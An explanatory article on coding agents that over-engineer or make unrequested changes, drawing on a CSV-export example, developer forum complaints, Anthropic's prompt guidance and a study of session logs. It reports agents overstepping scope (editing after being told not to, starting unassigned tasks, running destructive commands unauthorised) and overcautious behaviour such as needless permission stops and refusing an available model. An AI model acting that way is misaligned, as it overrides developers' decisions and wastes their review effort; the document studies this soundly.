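# Coding agents that impose their own engineering standards: over-engineering and unrequested changes

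## What counts as an unrequested engineering standard

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming request. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Developers often receive changes they did not ask for, such as extra layers of structure, checks for errors that may never occur, new tests, reorganised files and renamed variables. Most of these changes follow a reasonable idea of good engineering, so it can be hard to tell whether the agent has helped or overstepped. Agents also leave out protections that developers would want but did not think to mention, such as a check on who may download a file. In both cases, the agent makes a choice that the developer's request left open.

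### From request to patch

The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When asked to fix failing tests, for example, the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The developer then gets a patch, the full set of changes the agent submits, and usually reads it as a diff, which shows the removed and added lines.

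The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and permissions. Some instructions come from the developer's message and some from a file of project conventions that the harness loads at the start of every session. The harness also inserts its own text. Anthropic warns users that this text may be the source of a rule they never wrote, such as adding a line that credits the model as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). An unexpected standard in a patch can therefore come from the model's training, the harness, or a line that a colleague added to the project file.

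Developers see little of this while it happens. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode that rarely asks for permission. A classifier checks most of the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as risky. An extra class or a new variable name is hardly risky, so the developer will usually first see it in the finished patch. Anthropic sensibly advises users to "Delegate, don't dictate", as they would with a capable colleague, but this leaves many engineering standards to the agent.

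### What developers leave unsaid

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which describe what a program must do, from non-functional requirements, which describe qualities it must have, such as security, speed, reliability and maintainability. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) explains that non-functional requirements are harder to elicit and verify because people express them in general terms such as "fast" or "secure", and because most qualities other than performance have no agreed measures.

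People also leave out what they expect the reader to know already. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, connects this habit with two older ideas. One is the maxim of quantity from the study of conversation, which holds that speakers say no more than the listener needs. The other is the "must-be" feature from product research, which customers never mention because they take it for granted. The omission does no harm when writer and reader share the same background, but otherwise the reader has no way to know that the requirement exists.

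Stating every requirement in the prompt is a poor fix, because models follow each one less reliably as more are added. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), and accuracy fell by up to 19% when more of them were stated in the same prompt. When a requirement was left out, the models still met it at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They did much better on format (70.7%) than on conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in certain situations. A check on who may download a file is similar to a conditional requirement, since it matters only when the wrong person tries. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all far behind current ones, so the exact percentages are dated. Developers still write short prompts, however, because they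 expect common sense to fill the gaps.

### An example: exporting the customer list

Suppose a company has an internal web application with a page that lists its customers, and a developer types this request: "add a button that exports the customer list as CSV". CSV is a plain text format, one line per record with commas between the fields, which any spreadsheet program can open. Apart from the button itself, a short function does the job:

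```python
@app.get("/customers.csv")
def export_customers():
    out = io.StringIO()
    writer = csv.writer(out)
    writer.writerow(["name", "email"])
    for c in list_customers():
        writer.writerow([c.name, c.email])
    return Response(out.getvalue(), mimetype="text/csv")
```

The developer did not mention that a customer's name may contain a comma, but a file that splits such a name across two columns is broken. The `csv` library prevents this. Beyond this minimum, an agent might add any of the following.

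| Addition | Sorting | What would change the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct handling of commas in names | Needed for the request | Nothing realistic |
| Permission check | Probably implied | Pointless if everyone who can reach the application may see everything |
| Tests | Optional | Implied if the project tests every new feature |
| Audit log of who exported what | Optional | Compulsory if a law or company policy demands a record |
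| Retry wrapper around the customer query | Optional | Implied if the list comes from an unreliable outside service |
| General exporter interface | Matter of taste | Justified once somebody has asked for a second format |
| Renamed variables | Matter of taste | Needed if an old name clashes with the new code |

The optional additions give the developer something they can use, such as a record, a check or a way to recover from failure, while the matters of taste only rearrange the code without changing the program's behaviour.

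Almost every row is open to dispute, including the permission check. If the existing customer page admits only the sales team and the new address admits anyone who types it into a browser, the export lets people bypass a restriction the company already had. Most developers would call the check implied, but the button works without it, even in a demonstration to the boss. Security researchers call a model insecure by default when it produces exploitable code unless somebody explicitly requests security. The export function without a permission check is a small example.

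The audit log is harder still, because the deciding fact may lie outside the codebase. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* distinguishes an organisation's aims for a system from the business rules that bind it regardless, such as legislation, and says that security and privacy requirements often come from these rules. An agent that has read every file in the repository may still not know which rules apply. Whether tests count as unrequested depends on local custom. Google's *Small CLs*, the company's guide for its own programmers, says every change that adds or alters logic should include tests, but the same tests would be unnecessary in a throwaway prototype.

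An unrequested change is one that the developer did not ask for and that the requested work does not need in order to function. The permission check is also an unrequested change by this definition, and a welcome one, so calling a change unrequested does not imply that it is good or bad.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) try to make the sorting less subjective in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They split a patch into blocks that can be removed separately, remove them one at a time and rerun the task's tests. The patch's necessity precision is the share of blocks whose removal makes the tests fail. The method is repeatable, but it depends entirely on the tests. If the tests cover only the rows of the CSV file, the permission check counts as unneeded, just like a null check that serves no purpose. Goel and colleagues accept this and treat the unneeded share as an upper bound on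 the true excess.

Yao and colleagues divide the behaviour of a benchmark's reference solution into stated, implied and incidental parts. An agent must supply the stated parts and may ignore the incidental ones. To decide whether an unstated requirement is implied, they check how many models supply it. If at least half do, they count it as something a reader can infer, and if most skip it, they fault the prompt. For the CSV export, this would mean giving the request to 20 agents and counting how many add a permission check. The method is reasonable for grading benchmarks, where a reference solution and a reviewing model have already screened out behaviour the prompt never required. Without that screening, using it to identify unrequested standards would be circular, since a bad habit common to all models would count as evidence of what developers want. Yao and colleagues also point out that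 agents may make the opposite error of recognising a requirement and skipping it, partly because harnesses often include instructions to keep changes minimal.

### The forms it takes

Abstraction means adding a general structure where a specific one would do. The exporter interface is the typical case, with one parent class and a single child:

```python
class Exporter(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def export(self, rows): ...

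class CsvExporter(Exporter): ...
```

Defensive code consists of checks, exception handling or fallbacks for inputs or failures that may never occur. It looks harmless and sometimes is not. If the database fails, these lines hand the user an empty file that looks like a complete one:

```python
try:
    customers = list_customers()
except Exception:
    customers = []
```

Extra tests are ones that nobody requested, such as `test_export_with_no_customers()` and a dozen like it. They don't change the program itself, but somebody has to read them now and maintain them later.

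A refactor restructures code without changing what it does. Here the agent might move the customer query out of the existing page into a new `CustomerRepository` class and have both the page and the export use it. The page already worked, and now the developer has to check that it still does.

A style rewrite changes only how the code looks. The agent turns `for c in customers` into `for customer in customer_records`, or swaps single quotation marks for double ones throughout the file, and the diff shows forty changed lines.

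Two broader terms apply across these forms, and a patch can fit one without fitting the other. Over-engineering is building more structure, generality or protection than the task needs, as with the exporter interface. Over-editing is changing more existing code than a correct fix requires, as with the style rewrite.

### What human programmers recommend

Programmers argued about this long before language models wrote code. The best-known warning against building ahead is "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, from Extreme Programming, a method of the late 1990s. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to a conversation in which Chet Hendrickson listed capabilities that a system would soon need and Kent Beck gave the same answer to each. Fowler lists four harms of ignoring the advice. The team spends effort building the feature, delays something more useful, has to work around the added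 complexity in every later change, and must repair the feature if the guess was only nearly right. The exporter interface would need such a repair if somebody asked for Excel files with several sheets and typed cells, which `export(rows)` doesn't support. Fowler writes that any abstraction which makes the code harder to understand for current requirements is "presumed guilty".

*The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* argues that the rule still applies now that code is easy to generate. Beck had a language model write this explanation for future models, after finding in conversation with one that it did not understand the rule. The piece argues that typing was never the main expense. Building structure early commits the project to a guess before the information has arrived, and it brings costs forward, however little the code itself cost. Free generation only makes this mistake easier. The argument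 is persuasive for the exporter interface. It has less force against an audit log, because records from the months before the log was built can never be recovered.

Fowler exempts refactoring and tests from YAGNI because they keep code easy to change, and a team can postpone features only if change is easy. YAGNI is therefore a reason to reject the exporter interface, but not the tests or the new variable names.

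The relevant custom is to keep each change small and focused. Google advises programmers to put refactoring in a separate change from a feature or bug fix, calls 100 lines a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large, and lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. Beck is stricter in *Structure & Behavior PRs*. He writes that a pull request, the usual way to propose a patch for review, should change either the structure of the code or its behaviour, never both.

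Martin takes the opposite view in *The Boy Scout Rule*, which asks programmers to "Always check a module in cleaner than when you checked it out." He wants anyone who touches a module to clean up at least one other thing in it, whoever made the mess. His examples are better names, shorter functions and even an added interface "to decouple policy from detail", which is close to a description of the exporter. A programmer who renames one variable while adding the CSV button therefore does what Martin asks and what Google's guide permits, since the guide allows small cleanups in the same change, but breaks Beck's rule. This disagreement predates coding agents. But Martin has in mind a team whose members clean up after each other and live with the results, whereas somebody else has to read the changes when an agent renames forty variables.

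Research on human developers calls a commit tangled when it addresses several concerns at once. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Only 17% to 32% of all changes fixed the bug, and much of the rest was tests and documentation. In production code, which is the code that runs for users, the share was 66% to 87%. Extra material in an agent's patch is therefore not in itself a departure from human practice. The labellers also failed to agree on 14.3% of the lines in production files, mostly over whether a change belonged to the fix or was unrelated. Since experienced people could not always settle that question for finished human commits, the disputes over the CSV table are unsurprising.

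Style guides are more confident about separating changes than the experimental evidence on review justifies. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed a change of about 100 lines with three planted defects. Half reviewed a new feature and a refactor in one pull request, and half reviewed them separately. The group with the combined pull request raised six false alarms, against one in the other group. It found about as many real defects (20 against 17) and took about as long. The sample was small and the patch was of a size Google considers reasonable, so the result gives modest support to separate changes but doesn't show what happens at 1,000 lines.

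Unrequested changes also cause problems after review. Contieri (2026), in *AI Coding Tip 042*, points out that a developer cannot revert the requested change without losing the unrequested ones bundled with it, and that a defect in an unrequested change cannot be traced to a ticket. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agent-written pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them.

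### Imposing a standard or misreading the request

When an agent adds something for the developer's own good, the natural word is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with another person, against their will, on the claim that the person will be better off or protected from harm. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines it more broadly to include interfering with someone's decision-making without their consent or without regard for their values.

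The wider definition suits coding agents better, because a developer who never thought about audit logs has no wishes about them for an agent to oppose, but has not consented to one either. An agent that adds the log without mentioning it has made a silent decision. It could instead deliver the plain export, flag that the application keeps no record of downloads, and let the developer decide. The definition excludes an agent that insists on a permission check for the export, because the check mainly protects third parties, the customers whose data is in the file, rather than the developer. Whether an act of paternalism is justified depends on further tests, such as the size of the harm and how easily the person can undo the interference.

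Misunderstanding a request is different from imposing an unrequested standard. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in real coding sessions. An agent misreads intent when it acts on a wrong interpretation, as when a developer asks for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and gets endless scrolling. It overreaches when it takes actions beyond the stated scope. It violates a constraint when it breaks an explicit instruction. One cause they identify for such violations is the "default-driven override", where the agent follows a plausible habit instead of a stated preference. In their example, a developer asked for a script to be kept minimal, and the agent added edge-case checks for data that had already been validated.

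In the CSV case, an agent that exports all 9,000 customers when the developer meant the 40 on the screen has misread "customer list", and one more sentence from the developer would correct it. An agent that exports the right 40 but wraps them in an exporter interface has understood the request, so explaining "customer list" further will not remove the interface. The clearest sign of an imposed standard is that the agent applies it despite an instruction against it, as when the developer writes "no new classes" and the agent adds one anyway. A weaker sign is repetition, such as the same retry wrapper around a CSV export, a login form and a date parser, since no single misreading would explain all three. Neither sign is conclusive from one patch, because the diff alone doesn't show why the agent made the change. It may have added the interface because it took "export" to mean that other formats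 were coming.

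## Developers' complaints and the instructions vendors wrote in response

Within weeks of Anthropic releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, were complaining that the model did more than they asked. Some had received unrequested engineering like that in the CSV export example. Others said the agent started work that nobody had given it. Developers have made similar complaints about later models, and have also complained that agents do too little. Anthropic has responded with written instructions, which it has since expanded, cut and rewritten several times.

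### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor

The most detailed complaint is a forum post, *Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?*, by a developer who had been happy with the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer's web page contained leftover labels from Tailwind, a styling library. A label such as `p-4` adds space inside a box, but only if the project has Tailwind installed. This project did not, so the labels did nothing, and the page already looked right. The developer explained this and asked the agent to remove the labels and nothing else. The agent removed them, but it also wrote CSS (the language browsers use for styling) to reproduce what each label would have done. The new styling broke the layout.

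This looks like an imposed standard, because the developer had ruled out further changes and the agent made them anyway. The agent may also have wrongly believed that the styling library affected the page. A careful programmer who removes such a library replaces its effects to keep the page the same, but here there were none to replace.

The same developer had linked the agent to a personal task database and asked it to check the day's tasks. The agent checked them and immediately began carrying them out, without a plan or further information. No idea of good engineering explains this behavior, but a third incident is closer to the subject. After making the changes the developer wanted, the agent ran builds and created test files that duplicated existing ones, before the developer had reviewed anything. The developer minded this less and could see the attempt at thoroughness, but had expected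 to do that part personally.

In another thread, *Claude 3.7 too eager to code*, users reported that the agent made edits when they asked it questions. The developer who started the thread added a rule telling the agent to plan first, but it had no effect. Others had more success ending each message with an order in capital letters to write no code, which one user shortened to "aoni", for "analysis only, no implementation". Several gave up and went back to Claude 3.5.

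Some developers who complained still liked the model. The blog post *Claude 3.7 Agent Rampages, and Why Magic Isn't Always Good* praises the model's elegant code and debugging, but compares the agent to an overeager intern who moves from one fix to the next until the project's structure is tangled.

Users mostly blamed the model, but Cursor had changed too. One user pointed out that the editor's old chat mode had edited code only on command, while the new agent mode resembled a more active mode that tended to make sweeping changes. In March, after Cursor released version 0.47, another user found Claude 3.7 much more restrained. If that impression was right, part of the behaviour came from Cursor's harness. The developer with the Tailwind labels thought their own list of rules for the agent, which had become "a bit ridiculous", might also be making things worse.

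### Later models and other vendors

By 2026 developers were making the same complaint about other companies' models. In an online discussion of over-editing that April, one developer praised OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for following instructions exactly but said it still did too much. Another wrote that an agent's work is easy to review when the diff matches the request, but hard when a one-line fix comes back as forty changed lines in four files, because the developer is then auditing somebody else's project. A third objected more to the quality of the agent's refactors than to the refactoring itself, and wanted the agent to stop refactoring so that they could give it more precise instructions.

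The discussion soon turned into the old argument about the Boy Scout Rule. One participant said programmers had always preached tidying code as they went but almost never did it. Agents do tidy as they go, which has made the drawbacks of the practice visible.

The fullest account from 2026, Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well*, concerns a whole subsystem. In it, the engineer Jochen Lillich describes Greenhouse, an interactive website and side project for which an agent writes most of the code. Just after the site was connected to the streaming service Twitch, the agent suggested a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. Its proposal was full of terms from the design of large distributed systems, such as durable ownership records, cleanup tombstones and operation fencing. Lillich did not understand the proposal but approved it because he trusted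 that the agent did.

The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewed the result and found it too flawed to save. Lillich then had the work split into smaller pieces. The second attempt appeared to succeed and produced a lot of code, with tests, for every situation that Twitch and the site could conceivably get into. One part handled the case where Twitch issues an access token (a temporary credential) but the site fails to store it. Lillich asked for a critical review of whether the everyday benefit justified the extra maintenance, and summarises the answer as "Heck no".

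Lillich had technically requested this work by approving the ticket. The agent had introduced its standard earlier, in a proposal that Lillich couldn't judge, so checking the diff for unrequested changes might have found nothing wrong. Lillich concludes that a developer has to understand the plan before the agent writes any code.

The agent's later explanation was that describing the job in the language of distributed systems had led it to design for one. This is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, particularly when the question assumes that something went wrong. The critical review has a similar weakness because Lillich's question hinted at the answer, but it does show that the agent could argue against its own design as soon as somebody asked.

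### Complaints that agents do too little

Other developers want agents to change more. In the April discussion, one complained that agents often preserve existing code when adapting it to the new requirement would be much better. Another tells the agent in advance which parts of the code it may alter and how freely, with mixed success. The agent usually makes the smallest diff it can, even if that means duplicating code or misusing an abstraction. A third developer deletes the design notes and key parts of the source, has a fresh session design the feature without them, then restores the originals and reconciles them with the new design.

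The CSV export shows how a small diff can cause bugs later. Suppose the query that fetches customers is inside the code for the existing page. An agent that avoids changing the page will copy the query into the export function. If somebody later changes the page to hide customers who have closed their accounts but forgets the copy, the export will still list them. Moving the query to a shared place would be better, even though nobody requested that refactor.

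A related complaint is that agents choose the quick fix over the sound one. One Claude Code user reported often fighting the model over wrong solutions whose only merit was that they took two lines. Several users suspected that the cause was the harness's own instructions, which told the model to keep things simple, and some published scripts that rewrite those instructions on the user's machine. Another developer was more forgiving and recalled that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 had added layer upon layer of abstraction, which is why many project files still tell agents not to over-engineer. That day, this developer was happy with a crude solution in one project and was pushing the agent to work hard in another.

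Some developers complain that agents ask for permission unnecessarily. The Product Compass, a newsletter, reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 stops for permission when the decision is obvious. For example, it asked whether to follow a naming convention visible in the folder it had just read, and in one session it ended five times by offering to update the documentation as well. The newsletter recommends instructing the model to do anything easy and reversible without asking, including refactors within the agreed scope, and to report it afterwards. Another developer's only complaint about Opus 5 was the opposite, that it goes ahead without stopping to clarify things. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* supports this second complaint, warning that the model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. The two complaints are compatible, since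 a model can ask about minor decisions and still guess at something important.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between projects, and no fixed default will suit them all. One developer in the April discussion said that an application that has been running for decades probably needs the smallest possible change, while an experiment less than three days old can tolerate a lot of rebuilding. Another replied that the right amount of change varies even within a single pull request, so the agent cannot always work it out by inspecting the project.

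### Counting complaints

The cases are specific enough, and come from enough different people and tools, to establish that agents over-engineer and make unrequested changes. How often they do so is unclear, because nobody knows how many requests went without incident for each complaint. Developers who get what they asked for have no reason to start a thread, and both Cursor threads open by inviting others with the same experience to join in.

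Complaints also cannot show whether the behaviour is getting worse, partly because developers now hand over far more work at a time. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that in the days of Claude 3.7 she read every permission prompt carefully and often refused, but that she now delegates most routine implementation. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the agent acts on its best guess of what the user wants whenever the prompt leaves something open, and longer jobs involve more of these guesses. An agent could therefore become more careful at each decision and still produce more unwanted code per request.

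### Anthropic's rules against over-engineering

A vendor's own documents are better evidence of the behaviour than developers' complaints, because a company has little reason to invent faults in a product it sells. The documents also help show when the vendor recognised the problem.

By contrast, Anthropic relaxed its instructions in the autumn of 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a comparison from that September, covers the system prompt, the standing text that a harness gives the model before the user's first message. It reports that Anthropic softened many commands for its new Sonnet 4.5 model, changing "MUST" to "should". Anthropic also dropped a ban on unrequested comments and about ten lines on following a project's conventions, such as copying its style and using its existing libraries. In a prompting guide from October, Anthropic told customers who liked the "above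 and beyond" behaviour of earlier models that they might now have to request it. That version of the guide had no section on over-engineering.

By 9 December, Claude Code's instructions had come to include a long list of prohibitions against over-engineering, according to *Claude Code System Prompt*, a full copy that a developer captured that day. The model should make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary. It should not clean up the surrounding code when fixing a bug. It should not handle errors that cannot happen, and should check data only where it enters the system, from users or outside services. It should not write a helper function for something that happens once or design for requirements that may never come, and it should prefer three similar lines of code to a premature abstraction.

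In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic offers almost the same list to developers who build their own harnesses. It introduces the list by saying that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility nobody requested. The company tells readers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, so it presumably did some testing, but it gives no figures. The prompt captured in December was addressed to Sonnet 4.5, which the warning does not mention, so Anthropic evidently applied the rules to more models than the warning names.

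In the CSV example, the rules clearly exclude the exporter interface, the renamed variables and, unless the agent knows of a law or policy that requires one, the audit log. They do not clearly exclude the `try` block that turns a database failure into an empty file. The rule against defensive code applies to scenarios that can't happen, but databases do fail, so an agent could add this harmful code without breaking the rule.

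Anthropic's December prompt made an exception to this restraint for security, which the model was to consider even when the user hadn't asked. It told the model to avoid introducing common vulnerabilities and to immediately fix any insecure code it noticed it had written. Its examples included SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into an input field, and it referred to the OWASP top 10, a standard list of serious web security risks. But the model can only fix problems it notices, and a missing permission check is easy to overlook because every line of the export function looks correct. The advice to trust internal code could even lead the agent to omit the check, if it assumes that the rest of the application already controls access.

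Some of Anthropic's other sample text encourages bigger solutions. *Prompting best practices* suggests asking for a general-purpose solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable", to stop models from writing code that merely passes the tests. If a developer pastes both samples into one prompt, the exporter interface satisfies the request for an extendable export but violates the ban on designing for future needs.

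Anthropic later added a ban on half-finished implementations to the sentence banning speculative abstractions, according to *03 - Doing Tasks*, a third-party copy of Claude Code's task instructions from spring 2026. Further instructions, which applied only to Anthropic's employees, told the model to run the code before declaring a task complete and explained that minimum complexity means "no gold-plating, not skipping the finish line". Anthropic had apparently seen the model stop early for the sake of simplicity, which is close to the complaint of the developers who patched their prompts.

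### The July 2026 cut

On 24 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company had been constraining the model too much. Anthropic staff had read records of their own sessions and found contradictory instructions within a single request. One source told the model to document code as appropriate, while another forbade comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to work through the conflict first.

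Shihipar's main example is a rule that told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The rule was wrong for users with other preferences and for complex code that needs a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The new prompt tells the model to write code that resembles the surrounding code in naming, idiom and density of comments. This is similar to the advice on conventions that Anthropic had deleted the previous September.

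In the interview with Willison, Shihipar and Wu gave more of the reasoning. Shihipar said that telling Claude not to do something has a very strong effect, and becomes confusing if the user later asks for that very thing. Wu said the team had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time and wrong otherwise. One told the model always to verify changes to the user interface, which is sensible for a new page but wasteful when somebody wants a single phrase replaced. Opus 4.8 and later frontier models get the shorter prompt, while older models keep the full version.

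Shihipar does not say in the post whether the rules against over-engineering were among the cuts. They probably were, at least in their old form, because they were a long series of prohibitions and Anthropic was deliberately reducing prohibitions while deleting four-fifths of the text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also suggests this. It offers the familiar wording about unneeded error handling, one-time helpers and hypothetical requirements as text that developers can add if they see unrequested tidying or refactoring. It would be odd to make this wording optional if the company thought every user of the model needed it. But the guide is for people who write their own system prompts, so it does not prove what Claude Code's prompt now contains.

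If Anthropic did remove the rules, the newer models may still need them. Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but those evaluations could easily miss an increase in over-engineering. Wu described them as mainly tests of capability, in which the model receives a complete task and a codebase and has to make the right decisions, fix the bugs and pass the tests. A patch with a needless exporter interface can do all of that. Her team is also building tests of behaviour that annoys users, but her examples were a model that tells people to go to sleep and one that stops after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue, neither of which concerns surplus code.

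### Guidance for the newer models

Anthropic's guides for later models still warn about unrequested work, though the particular fault varies by model. The most detailed guide is *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Model | What Anthropic warns of | What it suggests telling the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Extra files, needless abstractions, unrequested flexibility | Change only what the user requested or the task clearly needs |
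| Fable 5 | Tidying and refactoring at higher effort settings | Do the simplest thing that works well |
| Opus 5 | Added steps, and its own view of what the task should be | Mention a better approach in a sentence, then do the task as requested |
| Fable 5.1 | Fixes to nearby code, extra behaviour, too many test files | Report other problems in the summary and leave them alone |

The effort setting in the Fable 5 row controls how much the model thinks before and during a task. Anthropic says higher effort often produces the model's most rigorous work and best checking, but can also lead to more deliberation than routine jobs need. A developer who chooses a high setting for a difficult bug may therefore get some tidying along with the fix. In the same guide, Anthropic mentions that Fable 5 is occasionally defensive outside the code itself, making unrequested backup copies of a project's history.

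Anthropic advises developers using Opus 5 to delete instructions as well as add them. The model checks its own work without being told, so older prompts that demand a final verification step make it check too much. Some unwanted thoroughness therefore comes from rules that developers wrote for weaker models. Similarly, old instructions against over-engineering may now push agents towards quick fixes.

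The instruction for Fable 5.1 is more precise than the earlier lists. If the model finds an existing bug or a performance problem, it should report it without fixing it, unless the requested feature cannot work without the fix. If the request is ambiguous, the model should implement only the interpretation that the wording and surrounding code best support, and state that assumption. It may test its work in any way, but should add permanent tests only where the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change. Even then, roughly one test per stated behaviour is enough.

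For the CSV export, this lets the agent decide whether to add tests by looking at the project instead of relying on taste. If the project has a test file for each page, the agent adds one or two tests in the same style. If not, it tests the export with a temporary script, then deletes the script. The permission check is still difficult because the agent could treat it either as behaviour the task doesn't mention, and leave it out with a note in the summary, or as part of what any export from a restricted page requires.

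Anthropic says that with this instruction the model makes far fewer unrequested additions, commits much less test code, and completes its tasks about as often as before. This implies that the company compared results with and without the instruction, and that the extras were not helping the model complete its tasks. Anthropic gives no percentages and does not describe the tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers have measured the effects of similar instructions in controlled experiments.

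The Fable 5.1 guide also addresses the opposite fault, though the two fixes interfere with each other. The model sometimes stops to ask permission for a step that the original request already covered. Anthropic recommends telling it that the user is not watching and cannot answer, so it should go ahead with any reversible action that follows from the request. The company warns that this text can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A companion instruction reduces that risk by limiting the work to what the user requested and having the model suggest any further cleanup or documentation at the end. The Product Compass listed one such closing suggestion, an offer to update the documentation, among the faults of Opus 5.

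The index in *Prompting best practices* lists how the newest models differ from earlier ones. The differences include code ownership and approvals for Fable 5.2, and initiative and scope for Sonnet 5.5. The entry for Opus 5.5 has nothing similar, but it lists only differences from Opus 5, so the older model's habit of widening a task may have carried over unchanged. The guides are also weak evidence of a trend, because each describes what developers may need to adjust in one model and gives no rate to compare with the next model's. A vendor that published no such warnings would seem to have better agents, even if they behaved the same way.

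## What logs of real coding sessions show

Session logs record what the developer typed and what the agent did, so unlike forum complaints, they also cover requests that went smoothly. In one set of 20,574 sessions, about a tenth of the problems that developers objected to involved an agent going beyond the request. That share includes only problems developers raised in the chat, and they never mention a lot of unrequested code there.

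### How researchers found the problems

Tang and colleagues built this set from two collections. The larger has 14,789 sessions saved with SpecStory, a tool that exports agent chats as text files. Some developers publish these files with their code. The other 5,785 sessions come from an early version of the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Contributors to that dataset opted into a logging tool called Entire. Together the sessions cover 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026.

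Tang and colleagues counted a problem, which they call an episode, only if the developer pushed back in the conversation. If an agent adds the exporter interface to the CSV export, that counts as an episode when the developer replies "I didn't ask for that, take it out", but not when the developer deletes the class by hand or keeps it without objecting.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and wrote a short record of every breakdown it found, with quotations from the chat. Many of the 29,896 records were unsound. Some contained criticism of the agent for things that had not visibly bothered the developer, and others were based on the assumption that the agent had skipped a step because it didn't appear in the log. The model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 records. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read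 30 sessions to look for breakdowns the model had missed, and gave its coverage an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

The model also labelled each episode with a symptom (what went wrong) and a cause. To check the labels, two researchers classified 100 episodes independently and then settled their differences. The model matched their final answer for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes. The researchers had initially agreed on only 65% of causes, so the breakdown by cause is rough, while the breakdown by symptom is fairly reliable.

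### Overreach and overridden preferences

An episode can have more than one symptom, so the first three rows of this table overlap. The last row is a cause.

| Type of episode | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Self-initiated overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
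| Default-driven override (cause) | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

Overreach accounts for about 1,640 episodes and takes two main forms. In the first, the agent treats a question as permission to change something. For example, a developer who wanted a whole presentation in widescreen asked why its second slide was in landscape format, and the agent switched the slides to a squarer shape. In the second, the agent responds to a narrow task by adding infrastructure or changing the architecture. Only the second form resembles the exporter interface, so excess engineering makes up less than the full 10.20%.

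Tang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the overreach to "scope overreach", in which the agent understood the developer's request but deliberately did more. But they also found that the agent had misread the developer's intent in 39% of overreach episodes. Misunderstanding a request is therefore often hard to distinguish from imposing a standard, even with the whole conversation available.

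Default-driven override, in which the agent follows its habits instead of a stated preference, is the cause closest to an imposed standard. It caused 4.91% of the constraint violations (roughly 300 episodes) and 2.44% of all episodes (roughly 390). The category includes the edge-case checks on already validated data, but also cases that have little to do with good engineering. In one, an agent with outdated knowledge refused to call a language model that was available. In another, the agent joined two commands in a way that works in most Linux shells but not in the Windows shell the developer was using. More than a quarter of the cause labels are wrong, so the counts for a category this small could easily be too high or too low by half.

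Some imposed standards are also counted under other labels. The labelling instructions list an over-engineered solution as one way of misreading intent. In one constraint violation, a developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, and got a full migration workflow. The labelling model attributed 74% of constraint violations to a failure to follow a clear instruction, the cause it chose when the log showed no more specific reason. That group could easily include an agent that added a class after the developer wrote "no new classes". So neither 10.20% nor 2.44% is a good estimate of how much visible friction comes from unwanted engineering, and neither is their sum.

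Many constraint violations have nothing to do with engineering standards, such as when agents asked for confirmation after developers told them not to, or ran destructive commands without authorisation. Tang and colleagues trace 15% of all episodes to a gap or ambiguity in the developer's instructions, and 36% to an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. More detailed instructions could prevent some of the first group but would do little to prevent the second.

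### Editors, the command line and the trend over time

Developers complained more often in editors such as Cursor (about 13 episodes per 100 of their messages) than on the command line (about 5). Overreach was also a larger share of the episodes in editors. Together, these figures suggest that developers objected to overreach several times as often per message in an editor. They may notice more of it there because they work in shorter steps and see each change as it appears. But the interface may not be the cause, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and most of the command-line sessions are recent.

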